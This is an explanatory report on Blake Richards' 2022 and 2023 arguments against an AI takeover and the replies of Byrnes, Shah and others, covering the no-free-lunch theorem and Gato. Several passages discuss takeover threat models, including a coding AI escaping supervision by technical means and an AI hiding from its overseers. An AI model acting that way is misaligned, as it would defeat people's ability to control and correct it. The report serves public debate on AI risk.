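# Blake Richards' 2022 case against the AI takeover scenario

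## The 2022 interview and the takeover scenario it disputes

In a 2022 interview, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards argued that an AI takeover is unlikely because no AI system will be good at everything. He was disputing the takeover scenario, which many people who work on AI safety take seriously. In this scenario, an AI improves itself, becomes far more capable than people in every field, escapes their control, and seizes power or kills them. It is the best-known account of how AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future.

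Richards studies how brains learn. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022) that much of his research connects machine learning algorithms with how the cortex and hippocampus work. One of his questions is how the cortex could achieve something like backpropagation, the procedure engineers use to train neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from an error in the network's output and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. Real neurons can't run it in the form engineers use, so if the brain gets a similar result, it must do so in another way.

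At the time of the interview, Richards was an assistant professor at McGill University in Montreal and a core faculty member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. In *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards*, the data scientist Jon Krohn (2023) introduced him as an associate professor and advertised the episode partly on his view that AI poses no existential risk. Richards has since joined Google. His Google Research staff page, *Blake Richards*, lists him as a research scientist on the company's Paradigms of Intelligence team who also works part-time at McGill and keeps his position at Mila. His publications there include a 2025 paper on how the internal representations of language models change during training and a 2026 paper on what engineers could learn from the brain about saving energy. He studies the technology himself and has no objection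 in principle to machines that match the brain. In the interview, he called humans the proof that an intelligence of human breadth is possible.

Michaël Trazzi interviewed Richards for his podcast, The Inside View. The name comes from forecasting, where taking an inside view means predicting from the details of the problem at hand rather than from how similar cases turned out. Trazzi describes the podcast as a place for people to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI. He posted excerpts from the episode on 14 June 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, with a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put the full transcript on the podcast's site. In the episode, Richards refers to DeepMind's Gato paper as recent. The paper came out in May 2022, so they probably spoke only a few weeks before the excerpts appeared.

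Trazzi disagreed with much of what he heard. He had invited Richards because people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, mostly talked to each other. He wanted to learn which of their arguments a working AI researcher accepts and rejects, and then find the points that might persuade such a researcher to take the risk seriously. In the notes to another episode of *The Inside View*, he says more broadly that he invites guests with different views on the risk so that people across AI can talk and coordinate better. One reader of the excerpts thought Trazzi's stated aim for the interview was lopsided, because another reason to talk to sceptics is that they might be right. Trazzi answered that such conversations had already shown him places where the alignment arguments could be wrong or overconfident.

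He also asked readers to remember that these were intuitions from a podcast. Most of what follows fits that description. Richards hedged often and backed only some of his claims with results.

### The scenario as a chain

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would design a better one, which would then design an even better one. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

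The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the upheaval that would follow. He observed that people can run through "what ifs" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster would bring a future as different from the human past as people are from other animals. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", with developments that once seemed a million years away arriving within a century.

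Later versions usually start somewhere more modest than Good did. An AI becomes good at AI research, which in practice means largely at writing and testing code. It builds an improved version of itself. The improved version does the same, faster, and the gains spread to science, strategy, persuasion and everything else. At some stage the system can evade the people who are supposed to control it, and then it takes over. Kokotajlo and Alexander, in *AI 2027*, tell a detailed story of this general kind, in which AI agents speed up AI progress until a superintelligence with the wrong goals exists by the end of 2027. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at practically all intellectual work.)

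Good assumed from the outset a machine that is better than people at everything, so he did not have to explain how its abilities became so broad. The later versions differ in a way that matters for Richards, because anyone who starts with an AI that is good at code has to explain where its broader abilities come from.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Richards thinks the idea is incoherent if "general" means good at literally anything. He bases this partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. But his objection to the takeover scenario doesn't depend on the term AGI, and he made it mostly in terms of what a skilled programmer can and can't do.

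### A better coder is a better coder

This report calls Richards' objection the specialization argument. He was "not convinced" that an AI that is excellent at writing AI code is "going to be good at other things." Such an AI might produce AIs that are good at other things, or one that is only a better coder. Defenders of the scenario, he said, assume that the smarter version is smarter across the board, and "that's where I get off the train." He expected the new system to be better at something specific, such as programming, protein folding, or causal reasoning.

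In a made-up example, each AI builds a successor that is 20 percent better at coding, so coding skill grows about sixfold over ten generations. In the takeover scenario, the tenth system is also much better than the first at negotiating, planning a campaign or running a laboratory. In Richards' view, those skills depend on what the system was trained to do, and repeatedly building better coders does not improve them.

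Richards told Trazzi that people can, to some extent, keep getting better at producing AI systems with the help of AI systems, but he rejected the idea that this loop would become a runaway process.

But Richards also granted that a coding AI could generate AIs with different talents. The tenth-generation coder should then build a better biology AI than the first-generation coder did, and a better negotiation AI too. The collection would improve at every skill even though no single system would. A collection of specialists isn't obviously safer than one generalist if something coordinates it, and the obvious coordinator is the system that builds the specialists. Byrnes says he would count a system that can call on other AIs in this way as an AGI. Specialization therefore stops the runaway only if the coordinator can't use the specialists or people stay in charge of coordinating them.

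Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, took a different line in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He first wrote that he agreed with all of the quotations in Trazzi's post and couldn't see why any of them should make anyone more sceptical of existential risk. When another reader supplied longer passages from the transcript, including the one about the train, Shah said he still mostly agreed, though a little less than before. He accepted that an AI that gets better at coding will not necessarily get better at anything else.

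Shah rejected the step from there to "no singularity". He has in mind a feedback loop across the whole economy, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more "people", and more people to more ideas. He puts "people" in quotation marks because here they are AIs. With humans the loop is slow, because it takes decades to raise and educate a researcher, and richer societies have tended to have fewer children. If output can buy more AI workers directly, the delay shrinks to the time it takes to build computers and run copies. This loop doesn't require any system to rewrite its own code, or any single system to be good at everything.

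This avoids the objection as Richards put it, but the AI workers must together cover most of the work that turns ideas into output, including the parts that involve factories and power stations. If AIs stay poor at some essential kind of work, people remain the bottleneck there and limit the pace of growth. Shah's version therefore still requires breadth, but it can come from many systems instead of one, which is a much easier condition to meet.

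Shah added that he doesn't think recursive self-improvement is very important for AI risk anyway, as long as one believes that AI systems will become significantly more capable than humanity. Other statements of the case also put more weight on superhuman ability than on how it arises. For example, Grace (2022), who wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to find holes in the argument, begins her outline by supposing that people build superhuman AI systems, and first asks whether such systems would be "goal-directed".

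If Shah is right about this, then taking away the runaway changes how fast things happen and how much warning people get. Those are important, and a slow approach gives far more chances to notice a problem and fix it. But the danger itself would survive. Richards would have to show that systems more capable than people across most fields won't arrive by any route, including years of ordinary engineering by human researchers, and on that he offered a forecast. His reason for the forecast was what he had seen of trained networks, which in his experience transferred well to related tasks and much less well to distant ones. (Transfer means that training on one task improves performance on another.)

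### Would it know how to get away?

Richards had a second objection, related to the coordinator problem. To take over, the AI must also know how to avoid people's attempts to control it. He thought someone would have to create an AI that specializes in that. Otherwise, the "master AI" that programs the others would itself need to know how to manipulate people, and he did not think an AI that was "really good at programming" would be particularly good at that.

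This is a weaker guide to language models than to people. Many excellent programmers are not persuasive, and Richards may have had that comparison in mind, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people persuading, flattering and deceiving one another. The reader who had supplied the longer quotations made much the same point at the time, saying that language models already showed strong potential for both code and persuasion, which counted in favour of generality. The same reader thought Richards had at least shown that generality is a risk factor, so narrower systems would be safer.

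Shah again accepted the premise, finding it very plausible that the first coding AIs would not be very good at manipulating people. But he answered that they might not have to be. A system with strong technical skills could escape supervision by technical means, then use the time it gained to learn and plan. It would need to understand people well enough to know that they were watching and would object to its goals, but that takes far less understanding than manipulating them.

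This is the better of Shah's two replies because it accepts the premise of the specialization argument. Computer security is close to programming, so even if an AI's talent stays within one field and closely related ones, the skills most useful for getting past a digital barrier would be among the first that a coding AI had. Programming is therefore one of the least reassuring examples Richards could have chosen of a harmlessly narrow skill.

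To take over after escaping, however, the system would also need money and physical resources, and would have to overcome people's suspicion and do many tasks for which programming is little help. Shah covers all of this with the phrase about learning and planning, assuming that the system can pick up new skills on its own once it has time. Richards disputes that assumption. The reply therefore succeeds on the escape itself, but it doesn't resolve the original disagreement about whether an AI that excels at one thing can make itself good at the others.

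Richards' own concessions make his position here harder to defend. He allowed that an AI could be as general as a person, and perhaps somewhat more so. A person who programs for a living also knows how to lie, ask for favours and keep a secret. An AI that general would understand these things at least as well as an ordinary person, in addition to whatever superhuman abilities it had. His objection to escape therefore works against AI that is gifted but narrow, which is the kind he expected people to build. He was also less worried about AI escaping its owners than about what the owners would do with it.

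### Scale, data and architecture

Much of the interview concerned a different dispute, about scaling, which was prominent in 2022, especially at Mila. Scaling means improving models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more data and more computation. Ethan Caballero, a doctoral student at Mila and an earlier guest on the podcast, was the best-known champion there of the slogan "scale is all you need". Richards mentioned that he had argued on Twitter a day or two earlier with an Ethan, presumably Caballero.

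Richards thought AI needed scale but that scale alone would not be enough. Somebody must choose the training data with care, he said, and "you're never going to be able to escape that." He also expected architecture, the way the parts of a network fit together, to matter in the long run, because systems with a structure suited to a type of problem would beat others. His bet was on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, "plus other stuff" that would bring another big step up in ability.

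Richards thought it silly to say that scale alone had produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and DALL-E, its image generator. He said neither would exist without transformers and diffusion models (which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step), both of which he dated to the previous five years. He also pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Systems that learn their own way of learning had yet to outperform those that researchers had trained with components chosen for the purpose.

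The people most worried about takeover disagreed with little of what Richards said about scaling. Byrnes wrote that he would echo pretty much all of it. Shah doubted one point, because he expected that somebody could have matched GPT-3 using an older architecture with far more data, parameters and computation. He agreed that nobody would have done so by 2022, because of the cost. Trazzi guessed that Richards would accept the point about cost, but wasn't sure whether Richards thought matching GPT-3 this way was impossible even with unlimited money.

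Someone can believe that AI needs several more inventions and still fear a takeover, since researchers invent things all the time. Richards himself was predicting a new invention. Doubts about scale bear on when very capable systems will arrive and how they will work inside, but much less on whether they would be dangerous.

### Actions whose results come a month later

Richards also said that AI systems of the time could not do long-term credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a much later outcome, such as one that came a month after the action.

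The difficulty arises in standard reinforcement learning, where a common method discounts a reward by multiplying it by a number slightly below one for every step of delay. With a multiplier of 0.99, a reward that arrives a thousand steps after an action counts for about 1/23,000 of its full value. A system that makes one decision a second takes about 2.6 million steps in a month. Raising the multiplier gives distant rewards more weight, but the system then has millions of possible causes for each result and very little information to tell them apart.

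In the same part of the conversation, Richards discussed *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and nearly every careless move is fatal. A program that explores at random keeps dying and learns nothing. Researchers at Uber made progress by having their program record how far it had safely got and explore onwards from there. One commenter took this to mean that Uber had solved long-term credit assignment in 2018, and that the example should therefore make people more optimistic about AGI. One might reply on Richards' behalf that the example doesn't seem to support this, because the hard part of the game is finding a reward at all and the game plays out over minutes. The original Uber program could also reload a saved position at any time, which nobody can do with a business decision made in March.

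Shah agreed that reinforcement learning algorithms mostly couldn't do long-term credit assignment when they learned a task from scratch, but he doubted that powerful AI requires it. He described some alternatives. People or other AIs could tell the system along the way which of its actions were useful, as researchers had already done in training a model to summarize whole books. They could judge its reasoning instead of waiting for the outcome. Or they could train it just to predict a sufficiently hard body of data, and hope that it learns general methods of planning because good predictions require them. He pointed out that humans don't do their long-term planning by trial and error either.

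Trazzi defended Richards at this point. Richards had made the remarks on credit assignment while describing his own laboratory's research, not as evidence that powerful AI is hard to build. They belong in a list of what AI could not do in 2022, and it would be unfair to test his case against the takeover scenario by whether they later held up.

### "Weird silly behaviors"

Trazzi asked Richards what would change his mind. Richards said researchers would have to increase scale without changing the architecture or the way they feed in data. The resulting systems would always have to seem to be doing intelligent things, so that "you couldn't find weird behaviors, no matter how hard you tried." The systems of 2022 impressed him, but a little probing also turned up "weird silly behaviors." If another couple of orders of magnitude of scale made those disappear, he would probably think that maybe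 scale is all you need.

Trazzi had introduced the excerpts as showing, among other things, what could change Richards' mind about existential risk. In his answer, Richards says only when he would accept that scale is sufficient, and a person could accept that and still think takeover unlikely. His conditions are also very strict. A model that never did anything silly would not meet them if a new training method was the reason. Nor would a model that scale had made brilliant at nearly everything, if a determined tester could still get it to make a foolish mistake.

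A commenter on LessWrong objected to the emphasis on mistakes, writing that an AI may well still show occasional silly behaviors while it speeds up research and takes over the world. The commenter argued that AIs will be better than humans in some areas and worse in others, and that humans would seem to have silly deficiencies from an AI's perspective too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader proposed collecting blunders by people and by AIs and asking the public to guess which were which. The reader predicted that people make plenty of mistakes that would look just as laughable coming from a machine, but admitted that this might be false.

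The objection is valid but incomplete. A system can be dangerous well before it is flawless, but how reassuring its mistakes are depends on what it is trying to do. In research, an occasional absurd idea does little harm because testing weeds it out. When an AI is hiding from people who are looking for it, one stupid mistake in a thousand may be enough to expose it. An AI with the faults Richards described could therefore contribute a great deal to building its successors while being rather bad at concealing anything from the people in charge of it, at least until such mistakes became rare.

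## What the no-free-lunch theorem shows about general AI

Richards expected AI systems to remain specialists because of a mathematical theorem and what he had seen of trained networks. The theorem is the only part of his case with a proof, and some of his critics didn't notice how careful he was about the proof's limits.

David Wolpert proved the best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, and each has a correct label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to guess the rest. As Byrnes explains in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (2022), the setting assumes complete ignorance about the function that connects inputs to labels, so every possible function is equally likely. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ such functions, and for every learner A:

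$$\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{f}\operatorname{acc}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

Here acc(A, f) is the share of unseen inputs that learner A labels correctly when f is the true function. Every learner averages 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

The proof pairs each function with another that is identical except that the label of one input the learner has not seen is flipped. The two functions agree on everything the learner saw, so it makes the same guess about that input in both cases, and the guess is right for one function and wrong for the other. All the functions can be paired this way for every unseen input, so the learner's average accuracy on unseen inputs, across all functions, is exactly one half.

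Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search problems in 1997. In the setting that Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, presents to his students, an algorithm tries points in a finite space, never the same one twice, and observes a value at each. For any two algorithms and any number m of tries:

$$\sum_{f}P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid f,a_1)=\sum_{f}P(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid f,a_2)$$

Over all functions together, both algorithms come across any given sequence of values equally often. Neither finds the high values sooner on average.

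### Three inputs and eight functions

With three inputs, a, b and c, each labeled 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. The learner sees the labels of a and b and guesses the label of c. The table shows how well three simple guessing rules do.

| a, b (seen) | c (unseen) | Repeat b's label | Opposite of b's label | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0, 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
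| 0, 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 0, 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1, 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 1, 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1, 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1, 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight rows. No other rule would do better, because every pair of visible labels appears in two rows, once with c labelled 0 and once with c labelled 1.

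If only constant functions occur, all three labels are the same, and only the top and bottom rows remain. Repeating b's label is then right both times, guessing the opposite is wrong both times, and always guessing 0 is right once. The rules tied before only because the list included six other functions with equal weight.

A learner that expects constant functions has an inductive bias, an assumption that makes it prefer some explanations of its data to others. Every learner that beats chance has such a bias, which works as long as the assumption fits the problems the learner faces.

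### How far the proof reaches

Richards concluded that if AGI means an AI that is good at literally anything, it "cannot exist". He is right if "good at literally anything" means outperforming every other learner at every possible task, because whatever a learner assumes, some functions violate that assumption, and another learner does better on those.

Richards acknowledged that the theorem covers all possible tasks, including "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs an AI to do. He said there is no mathematical proof for the tasks people care about, and offered an intuition instead. He thought one system might be good at a very wide range of things, perhaps even wider than a human's. But he didn't think any single system would ever fold proteins, make predictions, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat with you about your grandmother's latest visit. He expected separate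 systems for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation.

Trazzi wrote in his summary that Richards finds true generality impossible even if the theorem is restricted to economically valuable tasks, but in the transcript Richards claims only that generality across all tasks is impossible. Byrnes disagrees strongly with Richards about AGI, but when a reader complained that people misapply the theorem, he replied that Richards had not made that mistake. Byrnes had cut an explanation of the theorem from his reply to Richards because Richards was making a different argument.

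Richards goes beyond the proof when he says that an algorithm that is truly a jack of all trades will be "just mediocre at everything". That describes a learner that guesses by tossing a coin, which is right half the time on average whatever the function. But a learner that is broad only across useful problems need not be mediocre at them. Suppose useful problems make up one in a million of all possible problems, and a learner gets every one of them right. By the theorem, its average on all the others, which nobody will ever pose, must then be about 0.4999995, just below one half.

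Useful problems can still conflict. If two problems have the same answers for every example a learner has seen but different answers for later ones, no learner can get both right without more data. A specialist can also learn from fewer examples. A learner limited to constant functions needs only one, while a learner that allows for more possibilities needs more examples to rule them out. Breadth therefore requires more data and computation, but the theorem doesn't establish how much more for the tasks on Richards' list.

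Some results of this kind do limit what is possible in practice. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of the second law of thermodynamics, which prohibits perpetual motion. Whether a theorem applies in practice depends on whether its assumptions describe the actual world, and Wolpert's assumption that every function is equally likely does not.

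### Why one kind of learner works in many fields

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, examined how far real data depart from the theorem's assumption that all datasets are equally likely. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A random string has no description much shorter than itself, and nearly all strings are like that. At most about one in half a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, whereas real datasets compress well.

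Engineers designed convolutional networks for images, assuming that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues deliberately trained a small convolutional network on tables of data instead, covering subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, but the network still predicted unseen rows well. Its bias towards simple explanations accounted for almost all of this success.

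They found the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from small arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random parameters, assigned higher probability to simple repeating patterns of 0s and 1s than to more complex ones.

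The researchers also tested the common belief that small datasets need small models and large datasets need large ones. They combined an image network that did well on small datasets with another that did well on large ones, and added a penalty for relying on the larger network. The combination did well on both small and large datasets.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about which assumptions to build into a learner, and for real data their evidence supports this strong conclusion. But it doesn't refute Richards' intuition. In the experiment with the tables, the researchers trained a separate network on each dataset. One kind of learner can therefore serve many fields even if Richards was right to doubt that a single trained network could master them all at once.

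### The evidence from Gato

To support that doubt, Richards cited Gato, a single network that DeepMind had trained on hundreds of tasks, including captioning images, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. He said DeepMind's data showed that training within a domain transferred better than training across all tasks.

He was probably thinking of one experiment in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), by Reed and colleagues. They left four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, doing an assembly task with a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a 3D world, and playing Atari boxing. Then they trained a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. They compared four starting points: a model already trained on everything else, one trained only on tasks from the same domain, one trained only on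 images and text, and one with no earlier training.

The model trained on everything did best on the pole and robot arm tasks, followed by the same-domain model. The gap was smaller for the arm but consistent. On the apple task, same-domain training alone came close to the maximum reward of 19, which left almost no room for other data to help. In boxing, the model with no earlier training seemed to do best.

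Richards' description is therefore wrong for two of the four tasks, and the other two show no clear advantage for same-domain training over training on everything. A LessWrong commenter made this objection at the time, saying the all-data model was almost always ahead, but hesitated to draw strong conclusions from the results. They added that Richards' claim would be trivially true if the amount of training were fixed, because data that is more relevant always helps more. Reed and colleagues didn't fix the amount, since their all-data model had the same-domain data plus everything else.

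The evidence better supports his broader point, that networks transfer well to nearby tasks and poorly to distant ones. Training on images and text alone did not help with the pole task and worsened performance on the robot arm. It helped with the apple task, perhaps because that task's 3D world looks somewhat like the real one. Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's Generalisation*, took the main finding to be that a network learns a new task quickly after training on closely related tasks, slowly without such training, and more slowly still after training on unrelated ones. He saw no sign of a general skill at planning or strategy inside Gato, and guessed that it mostly recognised which task it faced and then handled each one separately. He also wanted tests on more than four held-out tasks before anyone made claims about generality.

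*A Generalist Agent* contains a result that would have supported Richards' argument better. Reed and colleagues trained a specialist network the same size as the full Gato, 1.18 billion parameters, on only 51 Atari games. It beat the average human at 44 of them, while the generalist Gato did so at 23. But the researchers had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and when they compared models of three sizes, the larger ones did better across their tasks. The Atari result shows that training on many tasks put one small network at a disadvantage in 2022, but not that the disadvantage would remain in larger networks. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Gato was at most weak evidence against the slogan "scale is all you need" and no evidence against AI risk.

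### General, but not universal

Byrnes challenged the intuition itself in *Response to Blake Richards*. He suspected that when Richards spoke of an AI "as general as a human", he pictured a fancier version of GPT or of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A very competent human who is asked to fold proteins and doesn't know how would download AlphaFold or, if it didn't exist yet, start reading papers and work on inventing it. An AI that is really as general as a human would do the same.

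So Byrnes replaced Richards' AI that folds proteins, manages traffic and manufactures materials with one that builds a system for doing each of these things, which sounds less obviously impossible. He asks readers to imagine the young John von Neumann, one of the most versatile mathematicians of the twentieth century, and whether he could build a state-of-the-art system for folding proteins if he had the relevant scientific literature, plenty of computing power and 30 years. He then asks whether von Neumann could build a robot traffic guard with a robotics laboratory and technicians, or a factory for new materials with a large pot of money. Byrnes answers each time that he doesn't know, but maybe. He grants that folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but argues that working out what would solve such a problem and then building it takes much the same skills each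 time.

Byrnes takes the "general" in AGI to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than holding in every case, as in "a general proof". The theorem rules out universal ability, which human scientists have never needed.

Byrnes expects AI to go well beyond von Neumann. It could copy itself and work as a team. It could also think faster. He reckons that chips run about ten million times faster than the brain, so even a machine 100,000 times worse than the brain at working in parallel would think 100 times faster than a person. It might also hold more complex ideas in mind at once. If it could not learn to write good advertising copy, it could train another AI that was gifted at it and ask for help. Richards had already raised this possibility, observing that society as a whole is good at art and science because it calls on different people for each. He wondered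 how far anyone would call such an arrangement an AGI, and Byrnes would do so without reservation.

The von Neumann example is more effective against a claim of impossibility than as a forecast. Nobody knows whether one mind could have done all three projects, and a large team built the real AlphaFold. Skill at inventing things may also be narrower than it looks. Byrnes also argues that the brain shows such a mind is possible, that Richards agrees a machine can do whatever a brain does, and that researchers, including Richards, are removing the obstacles one by one. Someone could accept all of this and still expect such a machine to take a century to build. But Richards claimed that no single system would ever do everything on his list, and on that point Byrnes has the better argument.

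### A society of specialists

One LessWrong reader was blunter, calling the argument against AGI "disappointingly stupid". The reader argued that people use the word to refer to whatever humans do that machines can't, and that this can exist even if it is hard to define, just as cats exist though people can't define a cat precisely. Another reader then supplied a passage that Trazzi's excerpts had left out, in which Richards allows for AI at least as general as people. The first reader still disagreed, replying that Richards had shown that something nobody cared about can't exist, while humans are better than apes at everything on his list and polymaths are better than the average human.

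The comparison between apes and people is the stronger objection. Abilities in many fields rose together from apes to people, which challenges the assumption that a gain in one field requires a loss in others.

Trazzi tried to state the best version of Richards' view. No living person could build the latest iPhone from scratch, but society can, because specialists divide the work and teach others what they know before they die. Similarly, as AI automates the economy, specialized systems may beat general ones at each job. The likely result is a society of many specialized AIs, perhaps well before any single system could do every job.

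This is plausible as a prediction about business, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. Another commenter answered that people specialize because their brains are limited, and that an AI that can be expert in one of two subjects could be expert in both with twice the capacity. The commenter suggested that a human-level AI might therefore pose no danger where a "humankind-level" AI would. People also specialize because each of them has to learn from scratch and has only one career to do it in, while engineers can copy a trained network in minutes. Companies may still have a reason to use narrow systems, since a small model that does one job is cheaper to run, but that doesn't stop anyone from building a broad one.

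### LeCun, Hassabis and "superhuman adaptable intelligence"

LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had the same disagreement in December 2025. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning whose view of AGI Richards had said he shared, argued that human intelligence is not general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a distinction Byrnes had drawn three years earlier. Hassabis argued that brains, given enough time, memory and data, can learn anything a computer could compute. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

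In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. People feel general, they argue, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen looks brilliant at chess compared with other humans but poor compared with an ordinary chess program.

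Both sides can be right, because people are extremely narrow relative to all computable problems but broad relative to the problems that come up in running laboratories, companies and armies. Only breadth on those practical problems bears on whether an AI could take over.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to perform better in practice, so they think different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. To support this, they cite the no-free-lunch theorem and argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each.

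The argument from resources depends on the assumption that effort spent on one task does not help with the others. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and Goldblum's team found that real-world data share a good deal of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a system asked to do both jobs might match the protein specialist if it developed specialized parts, as models that send each query to a different subset of their parameters already do to some extent. Seen from the outside, it would still be a single system that does both jobs.

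The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues draws no conclusion about existential risk. Its introduction mentions "doomers" as one camp in a confused public debate, and the rest is about definitions and research directions. Its proposal does little to support Richards' case against the takeover scenario. He doubted that an AI that excels at coding would also be good at manipulating people, but an AI that met the paper's definition could learn to outdo people at both, and at anything else people do.

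## The 2023 argument that AI would depend on people and cooperate

In 2023, Richards argued that even a superintelligent AI would need people, would know that it needed them, and would therefore look after them. This report calls this the dependence argument. He no longer relied on AI staying narrow. He made the new argument in two articles that year and again in his interview with Krohn on the Super Data Science Podcast, *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)* (2023), released on 7 November.

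He still told Krohn that he didn't believe in AGI. He defines intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, a standard of what is and isn't desired, and he thinks different norms make for different kinds of intelligence. A test can measure one kind, such as how often a system tells a dog from a car, but he doubts that anyone can measure general intelligence as a single thing. He accepted that a system gets closer to something like AGI as it improves on more and more tests, and he expected this to happen. He thought society produces so much data that engineers would be able to train systems "broadly good at most of the things" people test in one another, and that larger systems would keep improving across the whole range. Language models still lacked episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, which people use to plan.

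In 2022, he had said that no single system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about your grandmother. That doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 forecast, since protein folding isn't something people are tested on. The forecast is harder to reconcile with his earlier expectation that a coding AI would lack skills in planning, persuasion and strategy, because people do test one another on those.

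### How the two arguments fit together

Both arguments can be true. The specialization argument lowers the chance that anyone builds an AI more capable than people in every field, and the dependence argument lowers the chance that such an AI would turn on people. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance of a takeover by an AI of this kind. If someone thinks such an AI is 10 percent likely and would turn on people in 20 percent of cases, the chance of a takeover is 2 percent. If she later decides that the AI is 80 percent likely, she has to cut the 20 percent to 2.5 percent to keep the overall chance at 2 percent. These numbers are made up, but Richards' expectations moved in this direction, so his case against a takeover now depends much more on the claim about cooperation.

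The 2022 and 2023 arguments fit together less well for AIs of intermediate ability. In the 2023 argument, people are safe because the AI can work out its own interests. Richards told Krohn that the possibility of superintelligence makes him more confident, and that he fears "dumb AI systems" far more because they may blunder into a catastrophe. His example is the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which launches Russia's nuclear weapons automatically after any attack. An AI that is brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at nearly everything else would be dumb in this sense, and in 2022 that was roughly the kind of AI he expected people to build. It may be too limited to take over, but it would also lack the foresight that is supposed to protect people. Neither argument does much to address an AI that could do enormous damage but is too short-sighted to notice that it still needs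 the staff of the power station.

The 2023 argument keeps one part of the 2022 view unchanged, Richards' expectation that progress in digital work will bring little progress in physical work. Without that gap, an AI would not need people for long.

### Three ways one species ends another

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine, sets out the full argument. Richards wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded the Google team that Richards later joined, and with Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who work at the Université de Montréal and Mila. They were responding to a one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A companion article, *Fears about AI's Existential Risk Are Overdone*, appeared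 in The Economist in the same issue as a warning about those risks by Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director and a Turing Award winner.

The essay grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence will one day exist. Richards and his co-authors then dispute the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They point out that plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause the extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them surely more intelligent than plants.

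When one species does end another, they continue, it competes for resources, hunts and over-consumes, or alters the environment. They argue that AI does none of these at present:

- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks.
- It cannot physically hunt anyone. It could kill huge numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand them over.
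- Its effect on the climate is up to people, who decide how many data centers to build and how to power them.

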